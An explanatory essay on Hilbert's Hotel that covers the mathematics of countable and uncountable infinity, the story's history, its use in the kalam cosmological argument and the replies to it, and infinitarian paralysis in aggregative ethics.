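# Hilbert's Hotel and the Paradoxes of Infinity in Ethics

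## What is Hilbert's Hotel, and how can a full hotel take more guests?

Hilbert's Hotel is a thought experiment about a hotel with infinitely many rooms. Every room has a guest, yet the manager can find a room for anyone else who arrives, without sending a guest away or asking two to share. The German mathematician David Hilbert (1862–1943) used it in a lecture course at Göttingen in the 1920s to show how infinite collections differ from finite ones, and mathematics teachers still use it for that. Some philosophers use it to argue that nothing infinite can exist, and therefore that the universe had a beginning. A related puzzle in ethics is whether one more happy person makes any difference to a world that already has infinitely many. Both rely on the mathematics of the hotel, which requires little beyond whole numbers.

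### The room changes

The rooms are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, with no last room. Mathematicians call such a collection countably infinite, meaning that it has as many members as there are whole numbers. Its members can therefore be listed in an order that reaches any given one after finitely many steps.

When a traveller arrives, the manager asks every guest to move up one room. The guest in room 1 goes to room 2, and the guest in room n goes to room n + 1, which leaves room 1 free. In an ordinary hotel with 200 rooms, the guest in room 200 would have no room to move to, but in Hilbert's Hotel every room has a next one. The manager can make room for any finite number of new guests in the same way. In a version from the Institute for Advanced Study, the research centre in Princeton, twenty guests arrive and the manager moves the guest in each room n to room n + 20. The guest in room 1 goes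 to room 21, and the first twenty rooms become free.

If infinitely many people arrive at once, moving everyone up by a fixed number of rooms no longer helps, because it frees only that many rooms. Instead, the manager moves the guest in room n to room 2n, so room 1 moves to room 2, room 2 to room 4, and room 3 to room 6. The old guests now fill the even-numbered rooms, and the newcomers take the odd ones, with the kth newcomer in room 2k − 1. In *Paradoxes of the Infinitely Large*, the philosopher of science Norton has the newcomers come from an equally infinite hotel next door, where a fire alarm has gone off. He also describes a way to accommodate a guest who wants quiet. The manager moves the guest in room n to room 10ⁿ, so the old guests occupy rooms 10, 100, 1000 and so on, and the stretches of empty rooms between them grow without limit. A guest who wants a hundred empty rooms on either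 side can then have room 500.

(As a matter of hotel management the doubling is worse than it looks. When everyone moves up by one, each guest walks past one door and the whole thing takes a minute. When everyone doubles, the guest in room one million has a million doors to pass, and although each guest arrives eventually, at walking pace there is no hour at which all of them have arrived. The story ignores this. The mathematics requires only that each person has a room and no room has two people.)

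Next, infinitely many coaches pull up, each with infinitely many passengers. If the manager tries to house the first coach before the second, the second never gets its turn. One solution uses the prime numbers (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on), which are the whole numbers above 1 that can be divided only by 1 and themselves. There are infinitely many primes, so each coach can have its own. The guest in room n moves to room 2ⁿ, so the existing guests fill rooms 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The first coach takes the powers of 3, which are rooms 3, 9, 27, 81 and so on. The second coach takes the powers of 5, the third takes the powers of 7, and the rest follow the same pattern. For example, the passenger in seat 4 of the second coach goes to room 5⁴, or 625. No two people get the same room, because a whole number breaks into primes in only one way, as 625 does into 5 × 5 × 5 × 5.

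This scheme leaves rooms 1, 6, 10, 12, 14, 15 and all the others whose numbers are not powers of a single prime empty. So a hotel that was full with one infinite crowd has infinitely many vacancies after infinitely many more such crowds check in. To fill every room, the manager can follow the Institute for Advanced Study and arrange everyone in a grid, with the old guests in the top row, the first coach in the second row, the second coach in the third, and so on. The manager then assigns rooms along the diagonals that run from bottom left to top right. The first diagonal has one person, who gets room 1; the next has two, who get rooms 2 and 3; and the next has three, who get rooms 4, 5 and 6. Each diagonal is finite, so everyone eventually gets a room, and no room stays empty. The same method works for a parking garage with infinitely many floors, each holding infinitely many infinite coaches.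 The manager uses it to put the passengers on each floor into single file, then treats each file as one long coach and applies the method again.

### A crowd that does not fit

It would be natural to conclude that all infinite crowds are the same size and that the hotel can house any of them. That is false. Imagine a crowd in which each person wears a badge with an endless row of 0s and 1s on it, and suppose that for every possible row exactly one person wears it. Suppose also that the manager claims to have housed them all, one to a room. An inspector could then walk down the corridor and write out the badges in order:

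| Room | Badge |
|---|---|
| 1 | **0** 1 0 1 0 … |
| 2 | 1 **1** 1 1 1 … |
| 3 | 0 0 **0** 0 0 … |
| 4 | 1 0 1 **1** 0 … |
| 5 | 0 0 1 0 **0** … |

Now the inspector makes a new row by reading down the diagonal, the digits in bold, and switching each 0 to 1 and each 1 to 0. The diagonal begins 0 1 0 1 0, so the new row begins 1 0 1 0 1. The crowd includes someone for every possible row, so someone wears this one. That person is not in room 1, because the badge there has a different first digit, and is not in room 2, because the badge there has a different second digit. In general, the badge in room n differs from the new row at the nth digit, so the person wearing the new row has no room.

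The manager might reply by moving everyone up one room and putting the forgotten person in room 1. That produces a new list, and the inspector can go down its diagonal to find someone else who is missing. Every list leaves someone out. This is the diagonal argument of Georg Cantor (1845–1918), the founder of the theory of infinite sets, who in 1874 introduced a way to compare the sizes of infinite sets and showed that there is more than one infinite size. Mathematicians call a crowd like this one uncountable. The Institute for Advanced Study arrives at an uncountable crowd by adding layers to the parking problem (coaches, floors, garages). The manager can still house everyone when there are four thousand layers, but with infinitely many, the hotel is too small because each person's address is an endless row of numbers.

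### Adding and taking away

Cantor's measure of size is the cardinal number. Two collections have the same cardinal number if there is a one-to-one correspondence between them, that is, a pairing that leaves no member of either out and uses none twice. The cardinal number of the whole numbers, and so of the rooms, is aleph-null, written ℵ₀. The room changes are then proofs of three sums:

- ℵ₀ + 1 = ℵ₀ (the single traveller)
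- ℵ₀ + ℵ₀ = ℵ₀ (one infinite crowd)
- ℵ₀ × ℵ₀ = ℵ₀ (infinitely many infinite coaches, counting the old guests as one more coach)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity* (2021) explains that the sum or product of two infinite cardinals is the larger of the two. But 2 to the power ℵ₀ is larger than ℵ₀, as the diagonal argument proves. This is the number of people with badges, since each badge has ℵ₀ digits and there are two choices for each digit. It is also the number of points on a line.

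Subtracting ℵ₀ from ℵ₀ has no single answer. If every guest in an odd-numbered room of the full hotel checks out, ℵ₀ guests leave and ℵ₀ remain, in rooms 2, 4, 6 and so on. If everyone above room 3 checks out instead, ℵ₀ guests still leave, because rooms 4, 5, 6 and so on pair off with rooms 1, 2, 3 and so on. But this time only three guests remain.

Subtracting one number from another means finding the number that makes up the difference, so 10 − 6 is 4 because adding 4 to 6 gives 10. But adding 3 to ℵ₀ gives ℵ₀, and so does adding 0, 17 or ℵ₀ itself. Mathematicians therefore leave ℵ₀ − ℵ₀ undefined, for much the same reason that they leave 0 ÷ 0 undefined. The infinity of calculus, which is used to measure lengths and areas rather than to count things, has the same problem, because removing one infinitely large region from another can leave nothing, a finite region or an infinite one.

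Anyone who knows *which* guests left knows who is still there, but the number who left does not determine the number who stay. The check-outs are a later addition to the story. The historian of science Kragh (2014), in *The True (?) Story of Hilbert's Infinite Hotel*, traces them to the philosopher William Lane Craig, who argued in 1979 that no such hotel could really exist.

### Two ideas of size

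There are two everyday ways to judge whether one collection is bigger than another. One is to pair off their members. To find out whether a lecture room has more chairs than people, you can look for empty chairs or people left standing, without counting either. The other is the rule that a part is smaller than the whole. For finite collections the two methods always give the same answer, so we usually don't need to distinguish them. In a hotel with 200 rooms, for example, the odd-numbered rooms are only part of the whole, and if you try to pair them with all the rooms, you run out of odd-numbered rooms after 100 pairs.

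The odd-numbered rooms in Hilbert's Hotel are only some of its rooms, so in that sense there are fewer of them. But each odd-numbered room can be paired with a different room from the whole hotel, with none left over (1 with 1, 3 with 2, 5 with 3, 7 with 4, and so on), so when compared by pairing, there are just as many odd-numbered rooms as rooms in total.

Galileo described the same difficulty in 1638, using square numbers instead of rooms. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on are only some of the whole numbers, yet each whole number has its own square. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concluded that "equal", "greater" and "less" do not apply to infinite collections. Others thought such collections could be compared. In the ninth century, Ibn Qurrah held that infinities come in different sizes and that the multiples of three are a third of the whole numbers, apparently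 because every third whole number is a multiple of three. In 1851, Bernard Bolzano wanted to keep the rule that the whole is greater than the part, and he warned against taking a pairing as proof of equal size. Cantor instead used pairing to define "how many".

Cantor's choice has become standard, but others are possible. In the early 2000s Vieri Benci, Mauro Di Nasso and Marco Forti developed a theory of "numerosities" that agrees with Cantor about finite collections but keeps the rule about parts for infinite ones, so that there are fewer squares than whole numbers. Numerosity is a finer measure than cardinal number, because collections with the same numerosity always have the same cardinal number, but those with the same cardinal number may differ in numerosity. Adding one can also change Cantor's own ordinal numbers, which describe the order of a queue as well as its length. If a newcomer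 joins the front of an endless queue, the queue keeps the same shape and so the same ordinal number. If the newcomer stands behind everybody, with infinitely many people ahead, the queue has a new shape and a new ordinal number, although its cardinal number is still ℵ₀.

The hotel is surprising but not contradictory, because the two ideas answer different questions. After the traveller moves in, there are more guests by the rule about parts, since the old guests are now only some of the guests, but not by pairing. A contradiction would need a yes and a no to the same question. "Full" can also mean two things, that every room has a guest or that nobody else can have a room. The first implies the second in any hotel with a last room, but not in Hilbert's Hotel, which has no last room. Kragh accordingly denies that the hotel is a paradox in the strict logical sense, and Norton thinks it only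 looks like one until we adjust our default picture of infinity.

Norton also applies the trick to money, which makes it clearer where the extra room comes from. Suppose someone could open infinitely many empty bank accounts. Account 1 receives a dollar from an overdraft on account 2. A dollar from account 3 pays off that overdraft, a dollar from account 4 pays off the next, and so on, all at the same moment. Every transfer conserves money and no account ends in debt, yet account 1 gains a dollar. With a thousand accounts, the last one would be left owing the dollar, but with infinitely many there is no last account to owe it.

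The room changes work only if the hotel has infinitely many rooms at once. Aristotle called such a collection an actual infinite. He distinguished it from a potential infinite, which is always finite but grows without end. Someone who keeps halving a line, for example, has made only finitely many cuts at any stage. Similarly, a hotel that gains a room every day for ever is only potentially infinite. It has a last room every night, so if it is full, a late traveller must wait for the builders to add another. Some mathematicians, whom Norton calls a distinguished minority, have never been comfortable with actual infinites.

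### From Göttingen to Gamow

For decades nobody could say where the story came from. Books credited Hilbert without giving a source, and Kragh at first thought that the physicist George Gamow had probably made it up. Then the historian Tilman Sauer pointed him to notes from a course on the infinite that Hilbert gave at Göttingen in the winter semester of 1924–25. Hilbert's assistant Lothar Nordheim had written up the notes, which were not published until 2013.

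The hotel in the notes is essentially the modern one. Hilbert begins with a finite hotel, which can't take another guest when it is full, and then supposes infinitely many rooms with a guest in each. He moves every guest up one room to fit a single newcomer, says that the same can be done for any finite number, and adds that in a world with infinitely many houses and occupants "there will be no homeless". He then describes a dance with infinitely many couples, where the organiser can find a partner for a lady who arrives late by the same shuffle. For infinitely many late arrivals, Hilbert gives the doubling rule, n to 2n. According to Kragh, he attached no special importance to either example.

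Kragh dates the lecture to January 1924 in his abstract and main text, but to January 1925 in a section heading and his conclusion. January 1924 must be a slip, because the only January in the winter semester of 1924–25 is January 1925. *David Hilbert's lectures on the foundations of arithmetic and logic 1917-1933* (2013) also assigns the lectures on the infinite to 1924–25, as does *An episode in The old Mathematical Intelligencer* (Lamm, 2025), which prints the original German sentence about moving the guests. For the previous winter, the Göttingen State and University Library's catalogue of Hilbert's papers lists a different course, on the unity of our knowledge of nature. The semester is therefore secure, but the month is less certain because only Kragh names one.

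Hilbert did not publish the story, and it was nearly forgotten. Kragh found only one trace of it from the next two decades, an exercise in a 1938 German calculus textbook by Otto Haupt and Georg Aumann, which does not name Hilbert. In the exercise, a hotel with rooms Z₁, Z₂, … is full when infinitely many new guests G₁, G₂, … arrive, and the student must house them without evicting anyone or making anyone share.

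Gamow had spent the summer of 1928 at Göttingen, where he probably heard the story from Nordheim or from the mathematician Richard Courant. He included it in a popular book, *One, Two, Three … Infinity*, in 1947 and credited it to Hilbert. In a footnote, he cited a "widely circulating" collection of Hilbert stories by Courant, but admitted that nobody had ever written it. Gamow was a well-known joker, which may be why the credit was hard to take seriously.

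Gamow, one of the founders of big bang cosmology, believed that space was infinite, and he also used the hotel to explain how something already infinite can expand. In *The Creation of the Universe* (1952), he argued that infinite space can hold any amount of matter, packed tightly or spread thin, just as the hotel can take any number of guests without crowding. Norton spells out the comparison for a universe in which space itself stays fixed. In his example, a line through space is divided into equal blocks with one galaxy in each, and the galaxies drift apart as the guests do when they double their room numbers. Empty blocks open up between them everywhere, so matter gets thinner everywhere, but no galaxy disappears.

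### What Hilbert thought of the infinite

Hilbert would not have agreed with this. He thought the infinite was entirely sound as mathematics. He recalled that when he was a young lecturer, people held believers in Cantor in contempt, and in the 1920s eminent mathematicians such as Luitzen Brouwer and Hermann Weyl still resisted Cantor's theory. Hilbert called it a paradise from which nobody would drive mathematicians out. The phrase comes from an address he gave in Münster on 4 June 1925, which drew heavily on the Göttingen course. The printed version, *Über das Unendliche* ("On the Infinite", 1926), does not mention the hotel.

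In the same address, Hilbert said that the infinite "is nowhere to be found in reality". He considered it an idea in Kant's sense, a concept of reason that goes beyond all experience, which mathematicians could trust within the framework of their theories. Cantor held a similar pair of views. He thought infinite numbers were more real than physical objects, but he also believed that the physical universe was finite, and in a letter of 1887 he called the opposite view "monstrous nonsense".

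Kragh concludes that Hilbert used the hotel to show that the actual infinite cannot be part of reality, but the passage he translates does not really support this. It explains how infinite sets differ from finite ones, and Hilbert draws no conclusion from it about what can exist. His reasons for denying that the infinite exists in nature came from physics. He thought atomic and quantum theory had shown that the endless divisibility of matter is only an abstraction. Einstein's theory of gravitation had also made a finite universe possible, and Hilbert took the astronomical results of the day to agree with one. This second reason is weaker now, because cosmologists treat the size of the universe as an open question. The answer depends on the curvature and overall shape of space, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

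## Does the hotel show that nothing infinite can exist?

Philosophers of religion use Hilbert's Hotel to support one step in an old argument for the existence of God. The argument goes back to Islamic and Christian thinkers of the Middle Ages, and its modern name, the kalam cosmological argument, comes from the Arabic term for Islamic theology. William Lane Craig, an American philosopher and Christian apologist, revived it in 1979. Cohen, in *Endless Future*, sets it out in three lines:

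1. Whatever begins to exist has a cause.
2. The universe began to exist.
3. Therefore, the universe has a cause.

Craig takes the cause to be God. The second line might seem to be a matter for astronomers, but Morriston, in *Must Metaphysical Time Have a Beginning?*, holds that the big bang theory cannot establish it alone. Craig therefore also needs an argument that doesn't depend on astronomy, and one of his main ones is this:

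1. An actual infinite cannot exist.
2. A past without a beginning would be an actual infinite.
3. Therefore, the past had a beginning.

The hotel supports the first line of this second argument. Craig reasons that if an actual infinite were possible, Hilbert's Hotel would be possible too. He thinks such a hotel is absurd, so he concludes that an actual infinite is impossible.

Pamela Huby, a philosopher at Liverpool, reasoned in a similar way before Craig. In 1971 she listed the hotel among the paradoxes that believers in an infinite universe would have to accept, and concluded that the universe is finite in both space and time. According to Kragh, N. W. Boyce replied a year later that we might be living in something like the hotel. Boyce was thinking of the steady state theory, in which the universe has always existed and keeps expanding, while new matter appears and keeps its density the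 same. The galaxies are like the hotel's guests, and the expansion makes room for new ones. Physicists had already given up the theory because of the discovery in 1965 of faint radiation left over from the hot early universe. They had hardly noticed the arguments from set theory, and for years they had treated a universe much like Hilbert's Hotel as a serious possibility.

Craig found the hotel in Gamow's popular book and added the guests who check out. In a 2009 survey with James Sinclair, he also has the manager fill a half-empty hotel without new guests, by moving everyone in an even-numbered room to the room with half the number. The manager can even put two people in every room of a hotel that had one in each. Craig and Sinclair ask whether anyone can believe "that such a hotel could exist in reality."

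### Strange or impossible?

Many people answer that infinite things can exist. The philosopher Alexander Pruss, who has himself argued for a finite past, replies in his course notes, *Kalaam Argument, I*: "Infinity is weird. So what?" The physicist Roger Penrose similarly says in a documentary that the hotel is "not an absurdity" but simply what happens if you have infinity. Craig's own organisation, Reasonable Faith, quotes him in *Physicists & Philosophers Reply to the Kalam Cosmological Argument (Pt II)*.

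Craig agrees that the hotel involves no logical contradiction. He had said in a popular video that an actual infinite leads to "self-contradictions", but in *Physicists & Philosophers Reply to the Kalam Cosmological Argument (Pt I)* (Craig 2022) he calls that a short-cut for laymen. His considered view is that an actual infinite is metaphysically impossible, meaning that reality could not have contained one under any laws of nature, even though the description is consistent. He compares it with gold that has an atomic number other than 79, or a wooden desk that might have been made of ice. He says most philosophers would call these impossible too, although they involve no logical contradiction.

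Gold could not have had a different atomic number, because having 79 protons is what makes something gold; an atom with 78 is platinum. Nobody has found a similar fact about hotels, or about collections in general, that requires them to be finite. Craig relies instead on our intuitions about the hotel. He grants that intuitions about metaphysical possibility differ and that its boundaries are unclear, and he concludes that "skepticism" about real infinites is justified. That conclusion is too weak for his argument, which begins with the claim that an actual infinite *cannot* exist.

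Chow (2022), in *A Mathematician Reads the Kalam Cosmological Argument*, points out that intuitions of this kind have often been wrong. In the eighteenth century the Jesuit Giovanni Girolamo Saccheri worked out what would follow if the angles of a triangle added up to less than 180 degrees. He found no contradiction, but rejected the idea as repugnant to the nature of the straight line. Physicists now have good reason to think that space and time are not Euclidean. They also once thought that light, being a wave, must have a medium, and Einstein could not believe that nature was fundamentally random. Chow concludes that we should not reject a theory that fits the observations merely because it conflicts with a plausible metaphysical principle.

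His examples are all failures, so we can't use them to judge how often such intuitions are right. But they do make it hard to treat a feeling of absurdity as proof. Chow also questions the step from the hotel to other infinites. Even if the hotel is impossible, it doesn't follow that all actual infinites are. The hotel has rooms and guests who can move between them, and it's not clear why a universe with infinitely many electrons would have to allow for such a hotel.

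Craig comes closest to a contradiction with the check-outs. Infinitely many guests can leave, and either three or infinitely many remain, depending on which guests leave. Mathematicians leave ℵ₀ − ℵ₀ undefined, but Craig replies that this doesn't help with a real hotel, because "you can't stop people from checking out".

But the mathematics allows guests to leave, and each departure has one definite outcome, which depends on which guests leave. To get a contradiction, Craig would have to add the principle that taking equal numbers from equal numbers always leaves equal numbers. Chow identifies this as the principle behind the argument and notes that it can fail for infinite collections. We believe it because it holds for every collection we have counted, all of them finite.

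Chow also thinks that some of the apparent absurdity comes from the word "fewer", which we can understand either by the rule about parts or by pairing. Moreland (2003), in *A response to a Platonistic and to a set-theoretic objection*, defends the hotel argument against a similar objection, that "equals" and "less than" are ambiguous when applied to sets. He also answers Platonists, who believe that abstract objects such as numbers really exist. If they are right, infinitely many things exist.

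### A hotel without doors

Even if Hilbert's Hotel is impossible, it differs from the past in a way that seems to matter, because events cannot change dates the way guests can change rooms. The Battle of Hastings, for example, cannot move from 1066 to 1067. If the hotel's problem comes from moving guests around, an infinite past may not have that problem.

Craig replied by imagining the hotel without doors, so that the guests couldn't leave their rooms. Morriston (2010), a philosopher at the University of Colorado, quotes him from their correspondence in *Beginningless Past, Endless Future, and the Actual Infinite*: "Isn't it enough that we can mentally move the guests about?" Morriston first considers replying that someone could always put in a door, whereas nobody can move a past event. But he thinks Craig has a better point. Even if the guests could never move, the same rooms *could have*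 housed infinitely many more people, and Craig would find that just as absurd.

The same is true of the past. In a series of events with no first member, one a day, ending today, another event could have happened between each consecutive pair. Infinitely many more events would then have happened in the same stretch of time. Infinitely many of the original events might also never have happened, which would have left four if only the last four had happened, or infinitely many if every other event had been missing.

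The philosopher Landon Hedrick thinks that Craig can't combine this defense with his earlier answer about subtraction. As Philosophical Disquisitions' *Hedrick on Hilbert's Hotel and the Actual Infinite (Part Two)* (2013) explains, Craig had insisted that in the real world people can always check out. He can't say that if the guests are now locked in, but if they can leave, the hotel is no longer like the past.

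Craig seems able to escape this dilemma. In a footnote to his 2010 reply to Morriston, he says that he only needs to ask how many guests *would* be left if every other guest left, and he can ask that about people who can't leave. But then nothing happens in the hotel, and the supposed absurdity is just that an infinite collection has some parts as numerous as the whole and others that are not. Craig accepts this about the whole numbers, so he needs to explain why it is absurd for a collection of guests or events.

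### The two angels

Morriston's main objection is that the argument proves too much. Suppose God decrees that two angels, Gabriel and Uriel, will take turns praising him for one minute each, for ever. Gabriel gives the odd-numbered praises and Uriel the even-numbered ones. God also makes sure that every one of them will happen, so the angels can't spoil the example by giving up. This looks possible, and Craig agrees that the future could be endless. But God could have decreed other things instead, and they produce the same oddities as the hotel:

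| | The hotel | A past without a beginning | A future without an end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitely many more fit in | Everyone moves from room n to room 2n | Another event happens between each pair | A third angel, Raphael, gives a praise after each pair |
| Infinitely many are missing and a few remain | Everyone above room 3 leaves | Only the last four events happen | The angels stop after four praises |
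| Infinitely many are missing and infinitely many remain | Everyone in an odd-numbered room leaves | Every other event is missing | Gabriel stays silent |

Morriston argues that if these oddities show that the past must have had a beginning, they also show that the future must have an end. But few people think that an endless series of praises would be impossible even for God to arrange, so the oddities can't be a sign of impossibility.

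Craig replies in *Taking Tense Seriously in Differentiating Past and Future* (2010) that an endless future is only potentially infinite. However long the angels go on, they will have given only finitely many praises. The total grows without end, but it is not infinite on any day. Raphael's contribution is also finite at every stage, so nothing absurd happens when it is added to the others'. A past without a beginning is different because all of it has already happened. It can't be potentially infinite, since it would then have to be finite and growing backwards.

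He illustrates the difference with an example from the medieval theologian al-Ghazali, in which Jupiter goes round the sun twice for every orbit of Saturn. If they start now, Saturn falls further and further behind. If they have always been orbiting, each has completed infinitely many orbits, and the totals are equal.

Morriston had expected this reply. He agrees that the number of praises the angels *have given* will always be finite, but he was asking how many they *will give*. The collection of praises still to come loses a member every minute rather than growing, and it never runs out. For any number you choose, the angels will give the praise with that number, so the answer must be "infinitely many". Craig has sometimes called the number of future events "indefinite", but Morriston thinks that would make sense only if it were still undecided whether each praise will be followed by another,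 and in his story God has decided that it will.

Craig answers that there is no such collection to gain or lose members, because future praises are not part of reality. He says that the number of praises that *will be said* is "Potentially infinitely many", but that the number *in the series of future praises* is "None". Past events don't exist any more either, but he thinks they differ from future ones because they have been actual. He uses "the actual world" to include everything that has happened and nothing that has yet to happen.

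"None" is a puzzling answer. As Cohen notes, it can't mean zero, because the angels will certainly give some praises. He then imagines that God had decreed only four praises from each of the two angels. Eight praises would still be to come even though none was actual yet, so events don't have to be actual to have a number. Craig would need a special rule that future events can be finite in number but not infinite, and Cohen finds no argument for one.

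Craig could reply that "eight" might just mean that the angels will have given eight praises when they finish, and in the endless case they never finish. This would explain the difference without a special rule. *Philosophical Disquisitions*, which mostly sides with Hedrick, also finds some appeal in this thought, since the past seems complete in a way that the future is not. But the hotel argument probably doesn't depend on completeness. Cantor's test of size requires only a pairing, and we can pair the first praise with 1, the second with 2 and so on, just as we can with past events counted back from today. If such pairings made the hotel absurd, the same objection applies to an endless future.

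Some people could escape Morriston's argument by holding that the future is open, so that there is not yet any fact about what will happen. Craig can't easily do this, because he believes that God knows the whole future. Morriston remarks that since Craig also believes in everlasting life, he must accept an infinite future as literally true. Craig replies that God's knowledge is not divided into separate truths that one could count. Cohen answers that the same would apply to God's knowledge of the past, which then wouldn't contain infinitely many truths either.

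More recently, in Reasonable Faith's *Dialogue with Alex Malpass*, Craig fully agrees that the series of future events cannot be actually infinite, but says it can be "finite but endless". Morriston's parallel is not an objection to someone who accepts that time must have an end as well as a beginning, but Craig does not accept this.

### If the past no longer exists

Craig's presentism, the view that only the present exists, causes him another difficulty. Julius Caesar and his crossing of the Rubicon did exist, but neither exists now. In "Heartbreak at Hilbert's Hotel" (online 2013, print 2014), Hedrick pointed out that a presentist can believe in a past without a beginning and still deny that infinitely many things exist. On this view, infinitely many events have happened, but they no longer exist. If the hotel shows only that infinitely many things cannot *exist*, it does not rule out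 such a past.

Craig could avoid the problem by adopting the "growing block" theory of time, on which the past and present exist but the future does not. The theory would also let him distinguish past events from the angels' future praises. But he rejects it because he thinks only presentism avoids certain paradoxes about the passage of time. He also can't say that all times exist equally, because he holds that the universe would then never really come into being, and so there would be nothing for a cause to explain.

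Craig says it doesn't matter whether the events still exist. He uses Aquinas's example of a blacksmith who has been working from eternity and takes a new hammer whenever the old one breaks. The smith has broken the same number of hammers whether or not the pieces are still lying around. This is true, but it changes the claim. Craig now needs to show that infinitely many things can't *have existed*, even one at a time. Hilbert's Hotel doesn't show that, because all its guests are present at once. If the smith melts down each broken hammer and makes the next from the same metal, he never has more than one hammer, and it is hard to see what is absurd about him except that he never started working.

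Andrew Loke, a philosopher in Hong Kong, revived the hotel argument in a 2014 reply to Hedrick, which Cohen quotes. He imagines a builder who has been adding hotel rooms at regular intervals for as long as time has existed, and a machine that produces a guest for each room. Both the rooms and the guests last. If time had no beginning, there would now be a hotel with infinitely many rooms, all occupied. So if such a hotel is impossible, a past without a beginning is impossible too. Presentism does not answer this argument, because the whole hotel exists in the present. The angels do not seem to answer it either, since a builder who starts today will only ever have finitely many rooms.

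This improves on Craig's version, and Craig endorsed it in 2018. But it depends on the builder being possible. Hedrick (2020), in *Once more to the hotel*, argues that Loke must assume that things can come into existence out of nothing, presumably because the builder would otherwise need an infinite supply of materials, the kind of thing the argument is meant to rule out. With a finite supply, he would have to pull down old rooms to build new ones, much like the blacksmith with his single hammer. Hedrick also argues that accepting creation from nothing would conflict with a key premise of the hotel argument.

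Cohen has a different objection, aimed at those who believe in an all-powerful God. If a builder is going to add rooms for ever, God could create all those future rooms today, so an endless future would make the hotel possible too. But this assumes rather quickly that if God could create any one of the rooms now, he could create all of them together. Someone who thinks an infinite hotel is impossible will accept that God could do the first and deny that he could do the second.

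Loke goes further in *A New Hilbert's Hotel Argument Against Past-Eternalism* (2025), where he argues that the hotel is logically impossible in the concrete world, and that this rules out an endless past but not an endless future. If he is right, Craig no longer has to rely on a feeling of absurdity. But the contradiction can't come from the room changes alone, because the whole numbers behave in the same way and Craig accepts that their theory is consistent. It would have to come from a further premise about concrete things, and critics of the older argument will want a reason to accept that premise. *Infinite Cardinality and the Possibility of an Infinite Past* (2024), a conference paper, rejects both Craig's own use of the hotel and his separate argument that nobody could complete an infinite collection by adding one member at a time.

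Craig now refers readers who want a definite contradiction to a different family of puzzles, about Grim Reapers. In a version that Robert Koons published in 2014, there is one reaper for each day of a past without a beginning, and each issues a death warrant if and only if no earlier reaper has done so. Suppose one of them issued a warrant on some Friday. Then no earlier reaper had issued one, so Thursday's reaper should have issued one himself. This means that no reaper can ever have issued a warrant. But if none did, every reaper should have issued one, because no earlier reaper had.

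The contradiction is real, but it shows only that no such team of reapers could exist. Koons blames the endless past, but one could equally blame the instructions, which cannot all be followed. Cohen also reverses the puzzle, so that each reaper swings a scythe if and only if no *later* reaper will. An endless future then gives the same contradiction. Koons objects that nobody can respond to what has not happened yet, and Cohen replies that a God who knows the future could tell the reapers. In *The End is Near*, Schmid develops more such puzzles about the future and examines how closely they match those about the past.

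## Does adding people to an infinite world change its total value?

Suppose every guest in Hilbert's Hotel is happy, with a well-being of 1 on a scale where 0 is a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it and negative numbers are lives of suffering. In many moral theories, a world's value is the sum of the well-being in it. If nobody lives outside the hotel, that sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, with one term for each room, which equals ℵ₀ in cardinal arithmetic.

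The manager could try to raise the total by admitting another happy guest, or infinitely many. But ℵ₀ + 1 and ℵ₀ + ℵ₀ both equal ℵ₀, so the total would stay the same. Raising every current guest's well-being from 1 to 2 wouldn't change the total either, because this also adds ℵ₀ to ℵ₀. If a fire killed a thousand guests, the total would again be unchanged, because the survivors' well-being would still add up to ℵ₀.

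The breakfasts change how many people are at each level of well-being, even though they don't change the total. After the new arrivals there are ℵ₀ people at level 1 and nobody at any other level, just as before, but after the breakfasts nobody is at level 1. Similarly, the online essay *Change the labels, undo infinitely good improvements* argues that copying every happy person accomplishes nothing if there were already infinitely many, but that raising everyone by 1 is a real change as long as people's well-being has some upper or lower limit. Someone who goes by the total alone still has no reason to carry out any of the manager's three ideas.

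### Infinitarian paralysis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks we may be in the manager's position ourselves. In *Infinite Ethics* (2011), he directs his argument at aggregative theories, on which the value of a world is something like the sum of the values of its parts. The best known is classical utilitarianism, according to which we should maximize total pleasure minus pain.

He calls a world canonically infinite if it contains infinitely many good things and infinitely many bad things, each of at least some fixed finite size. Without this minimum, infinitely many good things could have a finite total value, as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … adds up to 1. If each is worth at least 0.01, their total value is infinite.

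The real world may well contain infinitely many people who are happy and infinitely many who are not. This is almost certain if there are infinitely many planets and each has some fixed chance of producing people. In her doctoral thesis, *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* (2018), the philosopher Amanda Askell writes that satellite measurements suggest the observable part of space is flat, which fits an infinite universe but doesn't prove one. She finds stronger support in the theory of eternal inflation, in which space endlessly produces new regions like ours.

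Suppose you save a drowning child in a canonically infinite world, and this adds 50 units of good. Infinity plus 50 is the same infinity, so the total amount of good doesn't change, and neither does the infinite amount of bad. The same is true of anything else you could do, since a person can do only a finite amount of good or harm. Every possible act therefore leaves the world with the same amounts of good and bad, so for a classical utilitarian, ending world hunger and causing a famine would be morally equivalent. Bostrom calls this result infinitarian paralysis.

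Subtracting the bad from the good doesn't give a definite total, because ℵ₀ − ℵ₀ is undefined. Bostrom shows this with a world that has infinitely many locations at +1 and infinitely many at −1. Taking two good locations with each bad one gives (1 + 1 − 1) + (1 + 1 − 1) + …, which grows to plus infinity, while taking two bad locations with each good one gives (1 − 1 − 1) + (1 − 1 − 1) + …, which falls to minus infinity. Both sums count every location exactly once, and nothing about the world makes either order the right one.

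Doubting that the world is infinite doesn't help either. Under standard decision theory, you multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Since a millionth of infinity is still infinity, giving even a one-in-a-million chance to a canonically infinite world makes the expected amounts of good and bad both infinite, whatever you do.

We could justify saving the child by ignoring the possibility that the world is infinite, since saving the child is better if the world is finite and does no harm if it is infinite. But the theory would still imply that famine and plenty are equally good if the world is infinite, which is cosmologists' best guess, and Bostrom thinks no acceptable theory can imply that. Ignoring infinite possibilities also leads to other odd decisions, such as refusing to fund research because it starts from the hypothesis that the universe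 is infinite.

Average utilitarians, who want the highest average well-being rather than the highest total, face a similar problem. In a population of a million, raising one person's well-being by 1 raises the average by a millionth. The larger the population, the smaller the effect, and with infinitely many people it is zero. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) suggests that average utilitarians who can affect only a finite part of an infinite world should treat the average of everyone else as a fixed standard. A new life would then count for the amount by which its well-being exceeds that standard. This restores a difference between acts, but only by ignoring the effect on the average of the whole world.

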